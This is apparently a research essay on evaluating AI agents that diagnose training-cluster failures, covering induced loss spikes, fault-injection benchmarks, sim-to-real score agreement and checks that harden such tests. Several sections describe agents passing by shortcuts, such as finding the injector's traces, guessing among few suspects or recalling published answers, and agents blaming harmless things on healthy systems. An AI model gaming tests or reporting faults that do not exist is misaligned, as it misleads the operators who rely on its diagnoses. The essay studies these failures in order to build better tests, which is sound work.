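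A tester can imitate part of this search with few runs. Healthy servers should all produce the same checkpoint in a deterministic test, so one recorded result can represent thousands of them. The tester then needs separate runs only for faulty servers and for false alarms, which might come from servers with a different software version.

Other parts need real equipment, because a fleet is the only source of data on how often defects occur and what triggers them. In 35 million GPU-hours at ByteDance, Lei and colleagues found 18 incidents on 13 GPUs, a rate of about one every eight days for a 10,000-GPU job. Only three of the 18 caused a visible training failure, so a count of interruptions, such as Meta's, could miss most of the corruption.

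Large jobs are also hard to reproduce at a smaller scale. Zheng and colleagues found that changing a job from 64 to 128 healthy GPUs shifted the loss more than a faulty GPU did. An agent therefore cannot attribute a difference in loss between a large job and a small rerun to faulty hardware.

A tester with access to retired hardware could put a defective GPU into a small server. This would produce realistic errors without a fleet, but the fault might not behave the same way for every agent tested. One of ByteDance's faulty GPUs passed every offline test after a reboot, then began corrupting data again a month later.

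## Producing loss spikes with known causes

Defective hardware can cause loss spikes, but a tester can also produce them on healthy GPUs by training a small model and changing a setting, the data or a line of code. The tester can then undo the change to check that the spike disappears.

A test first needs a rule for what counts as a spike. *K2-V2* (2025) and *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describe two generations of open language models, compare the loss at each step, $y_t$, with its recent history:

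$$z_t = \frac{y_t - m_t}{1.4826\,\text{MAD}_t}$$

Here $m_t$ is the median loss over a trailing window, and $\text{MAD}_t$ is the typical distance from that median. A step with $z_t$ above 5 counts as a spike.

### Six causes and their signals

| Cause | Signals | Change that should remove the spike |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate too high | Weights and attention scores both grow large | A lower learning rate |
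| Growing attention scores | The highest score climbs before the loss does | Normalising the vectors behind the scores |
| Bad stretch of data | Weights and attention scores stay smaller than with a high learning rate | Skipping or cleaning the data |
| Low-precision arithmetic | Gradients shrink when recomputed in 32 bits | 32-bit arithmetic in the affected layers |
| Optimizer setting | Gradients grow faster than the optimizer's running average | A shorter running average |
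| Error in splitting the work | One part of the model has a wrong gradient, which changes with the number of ranks | A corrected split, or the same step on one GPU |

If the tester fixes the random seeds and data order and uses deterministic software, all six should recur at the same step on a rerun. A rerun can therefore distinguish them from an intermittent hardware fault, but not from each other.

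**Learning rate and attention scores.** An attention layer scores how relevant one token is to another by multiplying a query vector by a key vector. If the scores become very large, nearly all the attention goes to a single token and training can fail. A high learning rate makes this more likely because it lets the weights that produce both vectors grow.

The classic small-scale work is *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (Wortsman, Liu and colleagues, 2023). Teams had reported failures in large models that did not appear in small models with the same settings. Wortsman and colleagues reproduced two of them in small models by raising the learning rate. In the first, attention scores grow, and in the second, output scores drift far from zero. The second appeared in a model with only 2.4 million parameters. Fixes from large models also worked in the small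 ones.

"Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities" reports that every run with an attention score above 10,000 diverged. The researchers used the trend in smaller models to predict that a 4.8-billion-parameter model would fail at a learning rate of 0.01, and it did. However, they studied slow divergence, not sudden spikes. They also forced the attention scores in a 10-million-parameter model to chosen sizes, and a tester could use this method to produce large scores without changing the learning rate.

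**Bad data.** In *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026) inserted random tokens into clean text. They trained a 540-million-parameter model 20 times at each noise level, drawing the noise from only five tokens. None of the runs diverged with 30% noise, and all 20 diverged with 70%.

They compared these noisy runs with clean runs in which a high learning rate caused divergence about as often. At step 1,000, high-learning-rate settings became unstable once the highest attention score passed about 4,000. Noisy settings became unstable at about 1,800 and never reached 4,000. The same thresholds held for models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, but a tester should measure them again for a different training setup. Wortsman and colleagues' threshold was higher, partly because they measured it later, at step 2,000.

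The noise in these experiments was spread throughout the dataset, so a short stretch of bad data may produce weaker signals. If only one data-parallel rank reads the bad file, that rank's loss will rise above the loss on the other ranks.

Finding the batch that triggered a loss spike doesn't prove that the data caused it. In *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026) examined the worst prediction during a spike in a 162-million-parameter model. Replacing the last token of the context with a comma cut the loss on that prediction from 610 to 12.7. But when they skipped the batches that triggered spikes, new spikes soon followed because the model was already unstable.

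**Low-precision arithmetic.** A tester can use float16, whose largest number is 65,504, to produce a true overflow. Overflow is much rarer in bfloat16, which covers about the same range as 32-bit floats. Recent bfloat16 failures came from rounding instead.

In *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails*, Qiu and Yao (2025) used four GPUs to reproduce a failure in which a GPT-2 model's loss exploded after several thousand steps. They used the same recorded batches in every rerun. Using FlashAttention only in layer 2 was enough to cause the failure, and replacing it only in that layer prevented it. Calculating the attention output in 32 bits also restored stability. This would make a good diagnosis task for an agent, because each rerun changes one thing and rules out part of the program as the cause.

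Rounding error can also produce symptoms like those of a high learning rate. In *Broken Symmetry in BF16 Attention*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a 450-million-parameter model that seemed to train normally for 25 billion tokens. Its gradient norm then grew a thousandfold without producing any NaNs. They froze the model and recomputed the backward pass of two attention layers in 32 bits, leaving the forward pass unchanged. The gradient norm fell by more than a factor of 100, so most of the gradient had been rounding error.

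In exact arithmetic, the gradients of one query's attention scores sum to zero, so anything all the keys have in common cancels out of the query's gradient. Rounding makes the sum slightly different from zero, and large keys magnify the error. In a four-key example from the paper, rounding one value from 1.0029 to 1 changes one component of the query's gradient from 0 to −24. In matched training runs, these errors drove the attention scores up, so an agent that sees high scores and blames the learning rate could be wrong.

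**Optimizer settings.** Adam and AdamW both update weights using the ratio $m/\sqrt{v}$, where $v$ is a running average of squared gradients. The setting $\beta_2$ controls how quickly old gradients fade from $v$. Their contribution halves in about 14 steps at $\beta_2 = 0.95$ and about 690 at 0.999.

With a long memory, $v$ can keep falling after the gradients have started to rise, which makes the updates too large. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam*, worked out when this causes a spike. In the simplest case, a loss with constant curvature $\lambda$, training becomes unstable when

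$$\frac{\eta\lambda}{\sqrt{v}} > 2\,\frac{1+\beta_1}{1-\beta_1}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\beta_1$ sets the memory of the average gradient. At the usual $\beta_1$ of 0.9, the limit is 38. Lowering $\beta_2$ reduced the spikes.

A tester can choose when the spike occurs by increasing the batch size and the learning rate together. *COPUS* (2026) reports that spikes occur at such changes because $v$ still reflects the old gradients. The spikes lasted only a few steps.

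**Errors in splitting the work.** Wen and colleagues found that some weights in DeepSeek-V4-Flash received eight times their correct gradient under 8-way tensor parallelism, because the gradient was summed across ranks twice. If this error is present from the start, Adam mostly cancels it, because the average gradient and the square root of $v$ both become eight times larger. If it begins partway through a run, $v$ grows gradually, so the updates are temporarily too large.

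### Whether small models reproduce the spikes of large runs

*K2-Horizon* documents in detail the loss spikes in a real training run, in which a 375-billion-parameter model was trained in two phases. Half of the spikes in the first phase lasted four steps or fewer. In one of the worst, the loss rose from about 0.9 to 5.4 and stayed above 2 for 151 steps. The gradient norm gave a clear signal only in the last ten steps before a spike, when the spike may already have been starting.

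Some spikes depended on the state of the run. After one jump in the loss, training resumed from step 199,500, and five of the six attempts that reached step 199,538 spiked there again. A replay from step 196,000 passed the same point without a spike, which suggests that the state of the model and optimizer also mattered. Without that replay, an agent could easily have blamed the data or a bug. A small model's training run is unlikely to reach the same state.

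How often spikes occur depends on more than model size. Engineers rolled the 375-billion-parameter run back 13.8 times per 100,000 steps in the first phase and 4.6 times in the second. Four smaller models needed at most 1.2 rollbacks each per 100,000 steps, but a 7-billion-parameter model needed 3.9, more than a 32-billion-parameter one.

Depth may matter more than total size. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, widening the model had little effect, but a 35-layer model diverged in 15% of runs with only 5% noise. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) reports no spikes in chemistry models with fewer than ten layers. A deep, narrow model is therefore a better stand-in than a shallow one of the same size.

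However, deeper models aren't always less stable to train. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) tracked six warning signs of instability in models of 8 to 20 layers. It used a training method designed to carry settings from one model size to another, and none of the signs worsened as the models grew.

Other spikes appear only in long runs. Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues trained 28-million-parameter models on 16 billion tokens, about 28 times the usual amount for their size. The models' output scores slowly drifted away from zero. Only the differences between scores affect the predictions, so this drift would be harmless in exact arithmetic. But bfloat16 numbers are about 0.008 apart just above 1 and 4 apart just below 1,000, so rounding eventually erased important differences. Models with a 32-bit output layer stayed stable.

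The learning-rate schedule also affects when spikes appear. *K2-Horizon*'s smallest model, whose learning rate fell during training, had 91% of its spikes in the first 40% of the run. The models that kept a constant rate had 43% to 67% of theirs by then.

A tester can avoid repeating a long run by saving a checkpoint shortly before the failure and starting every episode there. It is harder to show that the failure matches one in a large model. Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues used unusually high learning rates and acknowledge that their findings may not fully transfer to natural spikes in larger models. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) argues that small experiments cannot settle this question, so someone has to check the result at a larger scale. For now, an agent's performance on induced spikes is good evidence of whether it can tell known causes apart, but weaker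 evidence of how it would handle a spike like the one at step 199,538.

### How Amazon's agent tests its hypotheses

Plumbline, a system Wen and colleagues built at Amazon, shows how an agent can tell causes apart without repeatedly rerunning a large job. Its diagnosis takes four steps.

1. The agent reads the records that the failed job wrote on every rank and forms a hypothesis.
2. It narrows the search from the whole run to a rank and phase, then to a component, an operation and finally a line of code.
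3. At each level, it runs the cheapest test that could reject the hypothesis. This might be a check on fewer machines, or a single operation on a CPU.
4. It reruns the failed job with one change and the debugging tools switched off, to confirm the cause or the fix.

The last step is necessary because a small test can prove that code is wrong without proving that it caused the failure. Some faults also appear only in the full model or after many steps. If no remaining hypothesis can be tested with one job, a human reviewer decides what to do next.

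One of Plumbline's checks is especially useful for errors in splitting the work. It runs one training step on the first few layers of the model, then compares each component's gradient $g$ with a 32-bit reference from separate code:

$$s = \frac{\lVert g-g_{\text{ref}}\rVert}{\lVert g_{\text{ref}}\rVert}$$

A gradient that is eight times too large gives $s = 7$. The check fails if $s$ is more than four times the measured noise. In the tests that Wen and colleagues examined, healthy runs reached 3.44 times the noise and known defects started at 4.35, so the threshold separates them by only a narrow margin.

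In September and October 2026, Plumbline found 61 problems across five models and three training frameworks. Of these, 32 were silent, and at least 16 of those were in runs that passed their stability checks. In one case, rounding left 92% of the sampled weights unchanged when they should have moved, yet the loss looked normal. In another, a resumed job lost its optimizer's step count. This moved its loss as much as 3.7% away from the loss of a job that had never stopped, although the normal variation between such jobs was no more than 0.02%.

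Tracing also explained several failures whose symptoms were far from the cause. One hang came from a GPU routine that had no backward pass and that the program selected only for short documents.

These results are better evidence for the method than for the agent's skill. Most of the problems were errors in software for newly released models, not loss spikes, and there was no set of known correct answers to check the agent against. A second agent rebuilt each finding from the raw records, and a human reviewer confirmed it.

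### Three causes with nearly the same loss curve

A tester could use the same kind of comparison in a task where the loss curve says almost nothing about the cause. A small model trains on one server with eight GPUs. At step 5,000, it resumes from a checkpoint with 8-way tensor parallelism, and the loss soon rises and then recovers. Each version of the task has one of these causes:

- **Noisy data:** the next batches contain random tokens, spread evenly across the ranks.
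- **Double summation:** the ranks sum the gradient of one group of layers twice, making it eight times too large.
- **Wrong optimizer state:** the resume code divides that group's stored average gradient by 8 and its average squared gradient by 64.

The last two produce the same weight updates, because Adam uses only the ratio of the average gradient to the square root of $v$. With a steady gradient, the group's update $k$ steps after the restart is too large by a factor of

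$$r_k = \frac{8-7(0.9)^k}{\sqrt{64-63(0.999)^k}}$$

This factor is 1.65 on the first step and peaks at about 4.8 after 19 steps. With $\beta_2$ at 0.95 instead of 0.999, the peak would be about 1.1, so the tester needs the higher value. The tester must also turn off gradient clipping, because it would affect the two versions differently.

The tester can then adjust the noisy data to follow the same curve. A model can't predict a random token from a vocabulary of $V$ tokens with an average loss below $\ln V$. If the loss on clean text is $L$ and a share $a$ of the tokens is noise, the total is roughly

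$$(1-a)L + a\ln V$$

With a clean loss of 3.3 and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, 10% noise raises the loss to about 4.05. The tester varies the share of noise from step to step and uses trial runs to correct for the extra loss when the model first sees noise.

Several reasonable probes would not distinguish all three causes. Rerunning the job reproduces the spike in every version. Reading or skipping the batches can identify noisy data but can't tell the other two causes apart. Returning to the old parallel layout removes the spike in both of those versions, because both faults require the layout change.

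A better probe is to run one step from the checkpoint on a clean batch, using the new layout. The agent then compares the affected group's gradient and update with those from a correct run on one GPU.

| Cause | Gradient compared with correct run | Update compared with correct run |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy data | Same | Same |
| Double summation | 8 times as large | 1.65 times as large |
| Wrong optimizer state | Same | 1.65 times as large |

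The log should show only the total gradient norm, since per-group norms would reveal the double summation. If the affected group normally supplies 1% of the squared norm, the fault raises the total norm by about 28%. The tester should compare that increase with the norm's ordinary variation. The faulty code should be in a compiled library so that the agent can't find it just by reading the source.

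To confirm its answer, the agent corrects the suspected fault and reruns the job past step 5,000. An agent that guessed would name the right cause a third of the time, so the tester should also ask it to identify the affected batches or group of layers and to give the measurements that rule out the other causes.

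## Shortcuts that let an agent pass without diagnosing

When a tester injects a fault, the evidence can contain the answer as well as the symptoms. *Auditable Graph-Guided Root Cause Analysis for Kubernetes Incidents* (Kuvshinova and Jin, 2026) reports an example from ITBench's recorded incidents. Some of the faults were injected with ChaosMesh, a tool that creates an object in the Kubernetes cluster for each fault. The recording includes that object, and ITBench's answer key lists it as the root cause, so an agent can pass by finding the object without tracing the symptoms.

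### Finding the injector instead of the fault

Kuvshinova and Jin's agent solved all five ChaosMesh cases in their comparison, even after they removed the prompt's advice about particular kinds of fault. ITBench also scores how well an agent locates the fault. Across 19 cases of several kinds, the agent scored 0.95 for naming the root cause but only 0.53 for fault localisation, because it often named the injector without finding the first service affected.

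They then hid the injector's objects and made the first affected service the correct answer. In a single run over twelve ChaosMesh cases, the agent located that service in eight and gave a perfect answer in five. The new version also used more cases, a new answer key and modified code, so its results can't be compared cleanly with the earlier ones. It is still the more realistic test, because a production failure has no injector to find.

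Faults injected into a training job leave traces too. If a tester delays traffic with Linux's traffic-control tool, the agent can see the delay by listing the network card's settings. If the tester slows a GPU by locking its clock, the GPU stays at a normal temperature, unlike the overheating GPU that Xi and colleagues investigated. The tool that Altenbernd and colleagues used to flip bits appears among the libraries loaded by the training process.

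A tester can hide some of these traces by injecting the fault from somewhere the agent can't access, such as a network switch. Other traces are easier to disguise. For example, the tester could load the bit-flipping library on every rank but activate it on only one.

### Too few suspects

In *RCAEval*, Pham, Zhang and colleagues (2025) released 735 recorded failures from three demonstration applications with 12 to 64 services each. They injected faults into only five services per application. Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Free to Look, Free to Reason* that a random guess among those five is right 20% of the time.

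In *Does Graph Structure Earn Its Place in Microservice Root-Cause Analysis?*, Buljić (2026) tested such guessing on 375 of the cases. A program that read no telemetry ranked the services by how often each had been the root cause in other cases. Its top five included the correct service in 99.7% of cases. On RCAEval's main score, the average of top-1 through top-5 accuracy, the program reached 0.488, compared with 0.137 for a random ranking and about 0.86 for models trained on the telemetry.

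The guesser's score fell to 0.192 on an application it had not seen, because the service names were different. The score of a trained model without a graph fell from 0.864 to 0.671. Buljić suggests that the trained models had partly learned which services RCAEval tends to break, but three applications are too few to confirm this.

A tester can estimate how much guessing contributes to a score. If an agent truly diagnoses a share $d$ of the cases and guesses the rest with success rate $g$, its score is

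$$s = d + (1-d)\,g$$

With $g$ at 20%, a score of 60% means that the agent diagnosed only half the cases.

Emulation can also narrow down which ranks might be faulty, as can a recording with call stacks for only a few ranks. If PrismLLM runs eight real ranks among 1,024, an agent may assume that the fault is in one of those eight, which raises its chance of guessing the faulty rank from 1 in 1,024 to 1 in 8. The tester can prevent this by sometimes putting the straggler among the replayed ranks.

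### Sudden faults on a quiet system

An injected fault usually has an exact starting time. Pham and colleagues let each application run normally and then injected one fault. RCAEval's software gives each method the injection time, and *What a Pooled Leaderboard Does Not Say* (Hu, Liu and Fu, 2026) reports that the default recording covers 20 minutes around it. A program can compare the data before and after the injection and pick the service that changed most as the cause. Buljić's version of this rule scored 0.797.

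None of these studies measures how much of that score depends on knowing the time of the fault, but Pham (2026), RCAEval's lead author, warns in *Anomaly Detection and Root Cause Analysis for Microservice Systems* that most methods assume the problem has been detected correctly and may fail if detection is late or noisy. Some training failures have no clear start. For example, one GPU in Lablup's cluster replaced faulty memory rows for 55 days.

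*Rethinking the Evaluation of Microservice RCA with a Fault Propagation-Aware Benchmark* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether simple rules could solve existing benchmarks. Its program, SimpleRCA, raises an alert when a service's metric is far above its normal range, when its slowest requests take several times longer than usual, or when its logs contain many error words. It then blames the service with the most alerts.

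Fang and colleagues compared SimpleRCA, a set of simple rules, with published methods on eleven datasets from four benchmark families, mostly using the scores in the original papers. SimpleRCA ranked the right service first more often on seven of the eleven. On the six RCAEval datasets, it averaged 58% and the published method BARO averaged 24%, although BARO used only metrics while SimpleRCA could also use logs and traces. The published methods did better by 14 to 18 percentage points on the two Eadro datasets, which Fang and colleagues attribute to similar patterns in the training and test cases.

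The rules worked because services without an injected fault usually showed no strong symptoms. In 68% of the 737 cases, only the injected service showed strong symptoms. In another 18%, no service did, and in the remaining 14%, the symptoms were stronger in a service other than the injected one. Real training failures often resemble that last group, since one rank's delay in a collective operation holds up all the others.

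Fang and colleagues then built a harder benchmark of 1,430 cases with heavier traffic and longer chains of requests. Eleven published methods ranked the right service first in 21% of cases on average, and the best did so in 37%. SimpleRCA scored 28%, still better than seven of the eleven. As before, the timing of the failure is still a hint, because every recording has four minutes of normal operation followed by four minutes of failure.

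Most benchmarks also have one fault per case, so an agent can stop at the first convincing explanation. If a recording contains a second problem that nobody labelled, a reasonable diagnosis may not match the answer key. Bi and colleagues linked one of their failed cases to an unlabelled burst of activity on another machine.

### Incidents the model may have read

Public benchmarks usually include their answers, and companies describe their most interesting training failures in papers. A language model may have been trained on those answers or papers. Bi and colleagues told Codex not to use the network or try to identify the source of the data. These rules can stop the agent from looking up an answer, but it could still reproduce one from its training data.

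Their results show that the effect of memory is hard to measure. Three simple agents solved 80% to 94% of the cases from RCAEval, released in 2024, and 72% to 74% of those from OpenRCA 2.0, released in 2026. The older cases have had more time to enter training data. But NSigma, a statistical formula that cannot memorize cases, also did better on RCAEval, solving 59% of its cases compared with 25% of those from OpenRCA 2.0. The RCAEval cases are therefore probably easier, and memory may have added little or nothing to the agents' scores.

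To test for memory, a tester can write a second version of a published incident with the same initial symptoms but a different cause. In Tencent's incident, for example, slow GPUs were behind a misleading network alarm, so the second version could start with the same alarm but have a broken network port. An agent that blames the GPUs in both versions is probably remembering the paper.

### What happened when researchers screened the cases

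Bi and colleagues removed many of these hints before comparing agents. They drew on eight public datasets, deleted the injection tools' programs, log lines and events, and screened 542 cases, of which 348 (64%) passed.

| Reason for exclusion | Cases |
|---|---|
| Other problems before or near the fault | 69 |
| No evidence of the fault | 56 |
| Incomplete data | 38 |
| Fault began too late in the recording | 37 |
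| Several faults in a case meant to have one | 20 |
| Culprit or its data missing | 14 |
| Contradictory labels | 8 |
| Failed an early check for multi-fault cases | 5 |

Fault injection often produces cases with no evidence. In Fang and colleagues' work, 84.4% of injections had no effect that users would notice. In *Beyond Fixed Fault Models*, De Rosa, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026) injected 43 faults from a fixed catalogue into the cloud software OpenStack. The faulty code ran in 39 cases but caused an observable failure in only 21.

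Screening makes the answer key more reliable, but it can make a test easier. Bi and colleagues excluded cases with a noisy background or several faults, both of which are normal on a large cluster. A model helped decide which cases contained evidence, so the screening may also have removed cases with subtle evidence. It is better to confirm on a quiet system that the fault works and then add known disturbances, as SREGym does.

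Bi and colleagues chose 90 of the 348 cases and compared three kinds of method on them. The simple agents could investigate however they liked. One answered in a single call from a package of evidence, one wrote database queries, and Codex wrote its own analysis code. Five published agents followed procedures that their designers had partly fixed in advance. The remaining methods used statistics or causal models instead of a language model.

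The simple agents named the right cause first in 65% to 77% of cases, averaged over the mid-priced models tested. The published agents scored 16% to 53% and the other methods 6% to 39%, while random guessing scored 5.5%. In one case, a service stopped receiving requests, and another service's log showed the refused connections. All three simple agents found the cause, but the published agent FoA, whose procedure never read the logs, blamed the wrong service.

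FoA's poor result may partly reflect a missing hint. In its original paper, the alert includes the fault type, which determines the procedure FoA follows. Bi and colleagues withheld it because it would give away too much of the answer. With one model, FoA then fell back on its general procedure in 69 of the 90 cases. Bi and colleagues also had to rebuild three of the five published agents from the papers describing them, so the exact gaps between agents are less certain than the overall ranking.

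### Reports of faults that do not exist

All the cases in that comparison contained a fault. *FaulT-Bench* (Tseng, Bogahawatta and colleagues, 2026) also tests agents on healthy systems. It has 200 cases on eight emulated computer networks that run real routing software. The agent receives a user's complaint, called a ticket, and can run commands on the network. In 80 cases the ticket describes a real fault accurately, and in 48 it blames the wrong device or cause. In the other 72 the ticket reports a fault on a healthy network.

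Three agents did well whenever there was a fault to find, averaging 0.93 out of 1 with accurate tickets, 0.96 when the ticket blamed the wrong device, and 0.91 when it gave the wrong cause. But all three raised false alarms on healthy networks. Tseng and colleagues also rewrote the false tickets in different styles, and the agents did worst when the ticket was vague and named no devices or addresses.

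| Agent | False alarms, standard ticket | False alarms, vague ticket | No answer, vague ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| SADE, which has troubleshooting playbooks | 24% | 34% | 8% |
| ReAct, a simple loop of reasoning and tool calls | 16% | 45% | 8% |
| Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent | 11% | 74% | 49% |

The false-alarm rates exclude runs in which the agent gave no answer. Including those runs, Claude Code correctly reported a healthy network in only about 13% of its runs with the vague tickets.

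The agents usually established that the reported symptom was absent, but then kept looking until they found something harmless to blame. SADE had the most false alarms with standard tickets, possibly because its playbooks gave it more things to suspect.

A test in which every case has a fault rewards agents that always blame something. Suppose two agents each find the cause in 70 of 100 faulty training jobs. In the other 30, one agent guesses between two suspects and is right 15 times, while the other reports no fault. The guessing agent wins by 85 to 70. If the test also includes 100 healthy jobs, and the guessing agent blames a machine in all of them while the cautious agent does so in only 10, the cautious agent wins by 160 to 85.

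Healthy cases should look suspicious enough to need investigating. One case could copy the false alarm at AMD, where a coordinator marked two tasks as dead while their GPUs were running at full power. In another, steps could take longer because a batch contains longer documents.

### Checks for any stand-in

A tester can run the following checks on a simulator, an emulator, a recording or a live job before trusting its scores.

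1. **Guess without telemetry.** Give a simple program the list of suspects and the answers to other cases, but no evidence from the case itself. Then give the agent the opening report without any tools. If either does better than random guessing, the test has too few suspects, the report contains hints, or the model remembers the case.
2. **Look only for injection traces.** Write a rule that searches for the injector's files, settings, process names and log lines, and blames whatever they point to. It should do no better than chance. Leave an obvious trace in one trial case to make sure that the rule works. Buljić found that one of the study's own controls had given the same answer for all 375 incidents.
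3. **Blame whatever changed most.** Run a simple rule like SimpleRCA and publish its score beside the agent's. If the two are close, the test provides little evidence of diagnostic skill. Vary when faults begin, and let some develop gradually.
4. **Include healthy controls.** Run the injector at zero strength in some of them, so that its traces don't reveal which jobs are faulty. A few controls are not enough. An agent with no false alarms in 30 healthy jobs could still have a true false-alarm rate of nearly 10%.
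5. **Inject several faults at once.** Don't tell the agent how many there are, and penalise wrong names as well as missing ones. If two of eight GPUs are faulty, an agent that lists all eight finds both, but its F1 score is only 0.4.
6. **Shuffle names and order.** Hu and colleagues found that one method crashed with a newer version of a software library and returned the services in their original order. The benchmark scored that list as a diagnosis. If the faulty machine is always near the top, even a crashed agent can pass.
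7. **Score the evidence as well as the answer.** Cloud-OpsBench already does this. An agent should need both to pass, because good evidence can accompany a wrong conclusion. On FaulT-Bench's healthy networks, SADE had the highest score for reasoning, which includes whether observations support its claims, and also the most false alarms.

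## Measuring whether stand-in scores predict real-cluster scores

A stand-in can pass all seven checks and still give higher scores to agents that would do worse on a real cluster. To test for this directly, researchers can give the same agents the same failures on both and compare their scores. Robotics researchers have compared simulated and real tests this way since at least 2019. Researchers in autonomous driving make similar comparisons, usually between a simulation that needs little compute and a more interactive one.

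### Three measures of agreement

Suppose $n$ agents take both tests, and agent $i$ scores $s_i$ on the stand-in and $t_i$ on the real cluster. The Pearson correlation shows how close the pairs of scores come to a straight line:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (s_i-\bar{s})(t_i-\bar{t})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i-\bar{s})^2\,\sum_i (t_i-\bar{t})^2}}$$

where $\bar{s}$ and $\bar{t}$ are the average scores. It is 1 if the points lie exactly on a rising line and 0 if there is no linear relationship.

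A tester who only wants to know which agent is better can use the Spearman rank correlation instead. If $d_i$ is the difference between agent $i$'s ranks on the two tests and there are no ties, it is

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Spearman's measure ignores the size of the gaps between scores. Swapping two agents whose real scores differ by one point counts as much as swapping two that differ by 40. To correct for this, Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, introduced the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV). For each agent, it takes the worst mistake in the stand-in's ranking, measured in real performance, and then averages over the agents:

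$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \max_{j \in W_i} |t_i-t_j|$$

Here $W_i$ is the set of agents that the stand-in ranks in the wrong order relative to agent $i$. If $W_i$ is empty, agent $i$ contributes zero. Lower values of the metric are better.

All three measures stay the same if every stand-in score is 20 points too high, so a tester should report that error separately.

### Robots that slid along walls

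Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, tested nine programs that steer a wheeled robot to a given point in a room. They set up three layouts of cardboard obstacles in a laboratory, scanned each in 3D and loaded the scans into the simulator Habitat. Each program then attempted the same five routes per layout, running each route three times in simulation and three times on the robot. The 405 real trips took 40.5 hours.

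The Pearson correlation between simulated and real success rates was 0.18. All but one of the programs succeeded almost every time in simulation, but their real success rates varied widely, partly because of an error in the simulator's physics. The simulated robot slid along walls when it hit them, while the real one stopped, and some programs had learned to use the sliding to take shortcuts.

Kadian and colleagues then tried the simulator with sliding on and off and with eleven levels of random error in the robot's movements. The best setting had no sliding and raised the correlation to 0.844. When they scored the programs on how direct their routes were, the number of pairs in the wrong order fell from nine to five out of 36. But they chose the setting and measured its correlation on the same nine programs, so the correlation might be lower on new ones.

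An agent trained on a cluster stand-in could learn a similar trick. For example, if restarting a simulated job carries no penalty, the agent may learn to restart it repeatedly until the fault goes away.

### Making a simulation resemble the real test

Li and colleagues built SIMPLER, a set of simulated tasks for robot arms. They tested policies (the programs that control the arms) that other teams had trained on real robots. To make the simulation look more like the real scenes, they used photographs as backgrounds and copied textures from real objects.

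On tasks with Google's robot, the simulated and real success rates of six policies had an average Pearson correlation of 0.924 and an MMRV of 0.056. Li and colleagues also ranked the policies by how closely they predicted the actions in recorded demonstrations. This method had a correlation of only 0.308 and an MMRV of 0.375, so performance on recordings predicted success on the robot poorly.

Partial improvements in realism sometimes made the ranking worse. On tasks with a drawer, the MMRV was 0.087 in the plain simulation. Adding a photographic background and a realistic drawer raised it to 0.142, and also making the robot arm realistic lowered it to 0.050. Li and colleagues suspect that the policies did badly when parts of a scene didn't match. A tester who adds production log messages to unnaturally regular simulated timings might have the same problem.

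The simulation also has to match the particular real test. *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023) compared results on four real robot tasks with results on an existing collection of simulated tasks and found a correlation of −0.475. When the simulations copied the real conditions, the correlation was 0.895.

### Robot evaluations in 2026

Even higher correlations have been reported for several newer simulators. *RoboWorld* (2026) replaces the physical scene with a model that generates video of what the robot would see. Its scores for eight policies had a Pearson correlation of 0.989 and a Spearman correlation of 0.970 with a leaderboard of real-robot results. The evaluation took about 100 GPU-hours, and the correlation improved with more trials.

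*DREAM* (2026) reports correlations of 0.98 and 0.99 on two tasks, but from only three policies. A random ranking of three policies is correct one time in six. Simulated success rates were 7 to 14 percentage points below real success rates in all but one comparison.

The gap between simulated and real scores can be much wider even when the ranking is right. In a dish-stacking task from *SimFoundry* (2026), two policies succeeded in 100% of real attempts but only 34% and 64% of simulated ones. A third succeeded in 40% of real attempts and no simulated ones. The MMRV was still zero because the simulator never ranked a worse policy above a better one, but its scores for the two policies that did equally well on the robot differed by 30 points. In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026), by contrast, simulated scores were slightly higher than real ones.

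*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) is the most useful comparison for cluster testers because it tested five policies in three simulators and on a real robot. It varied nine tasks in four ways, by altering the lighting or image quality, moving objects, rewording instructions, or using unfamiliar objects. The table gives the Spearman correlation between simulated and real results for each kind of change.

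| Simulator | Appearance | Layout | Wording | Unfamiliar objects | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Arena | 0.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.575 |
| SIMPLER | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 | Not tested | 0.400 |
| REALM | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.700 |

VLA-Arena reproduced the real ranking perfectly for one kind of change and gave no useful information about another. SIMPLER did much worse than in the 2024 study, which used other policies and tasks. A simulator's correlation with real results may therefore not hold for other policies and tasks. Each policy had only five real attempts per task and kind of change, so individual entries are uncertain.

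REALM also came closest to reproducing which changes caused the most failures. In both REALM and the real-robot tests, unfamiliar objects caused the most failures and changes in appearance the fewest. In VLA-Arena, moving the objects caused the most. A cluster tester could make the same comparison by fault class, because an overall correlation could hide a mismatch, such as agents finding hangs hardest on the real cluster but stragglers hardest on the stand-in.

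Giving the policies a little training in REALM raised its average correlation from 0.700 to 0.875, probably because unfamiliarity with the simulator had been lowering some scores. Too much training can lower the correlation, because policies start to repeat fixed movements. Agents might also need some practice with a stand-in's tools before a test, on cases that aren't in the test.

### Cars that follow a recording

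Recorded telemetry doesn't respond to the actions of the agent being tested, a problem that driving research has also studied. nuPlan is a simulator built from recordings of human driving, and it tests planners, the programs that choose a car's path. In one mode, the other cars repeat their recorded movements whatever the tested car does. If the tested car brakes where the human driver kept going, the car behind may drive into it. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which describes nuPlan, notes that the simulation soon diverges from the recording when a planner makes different choices from the human driver.

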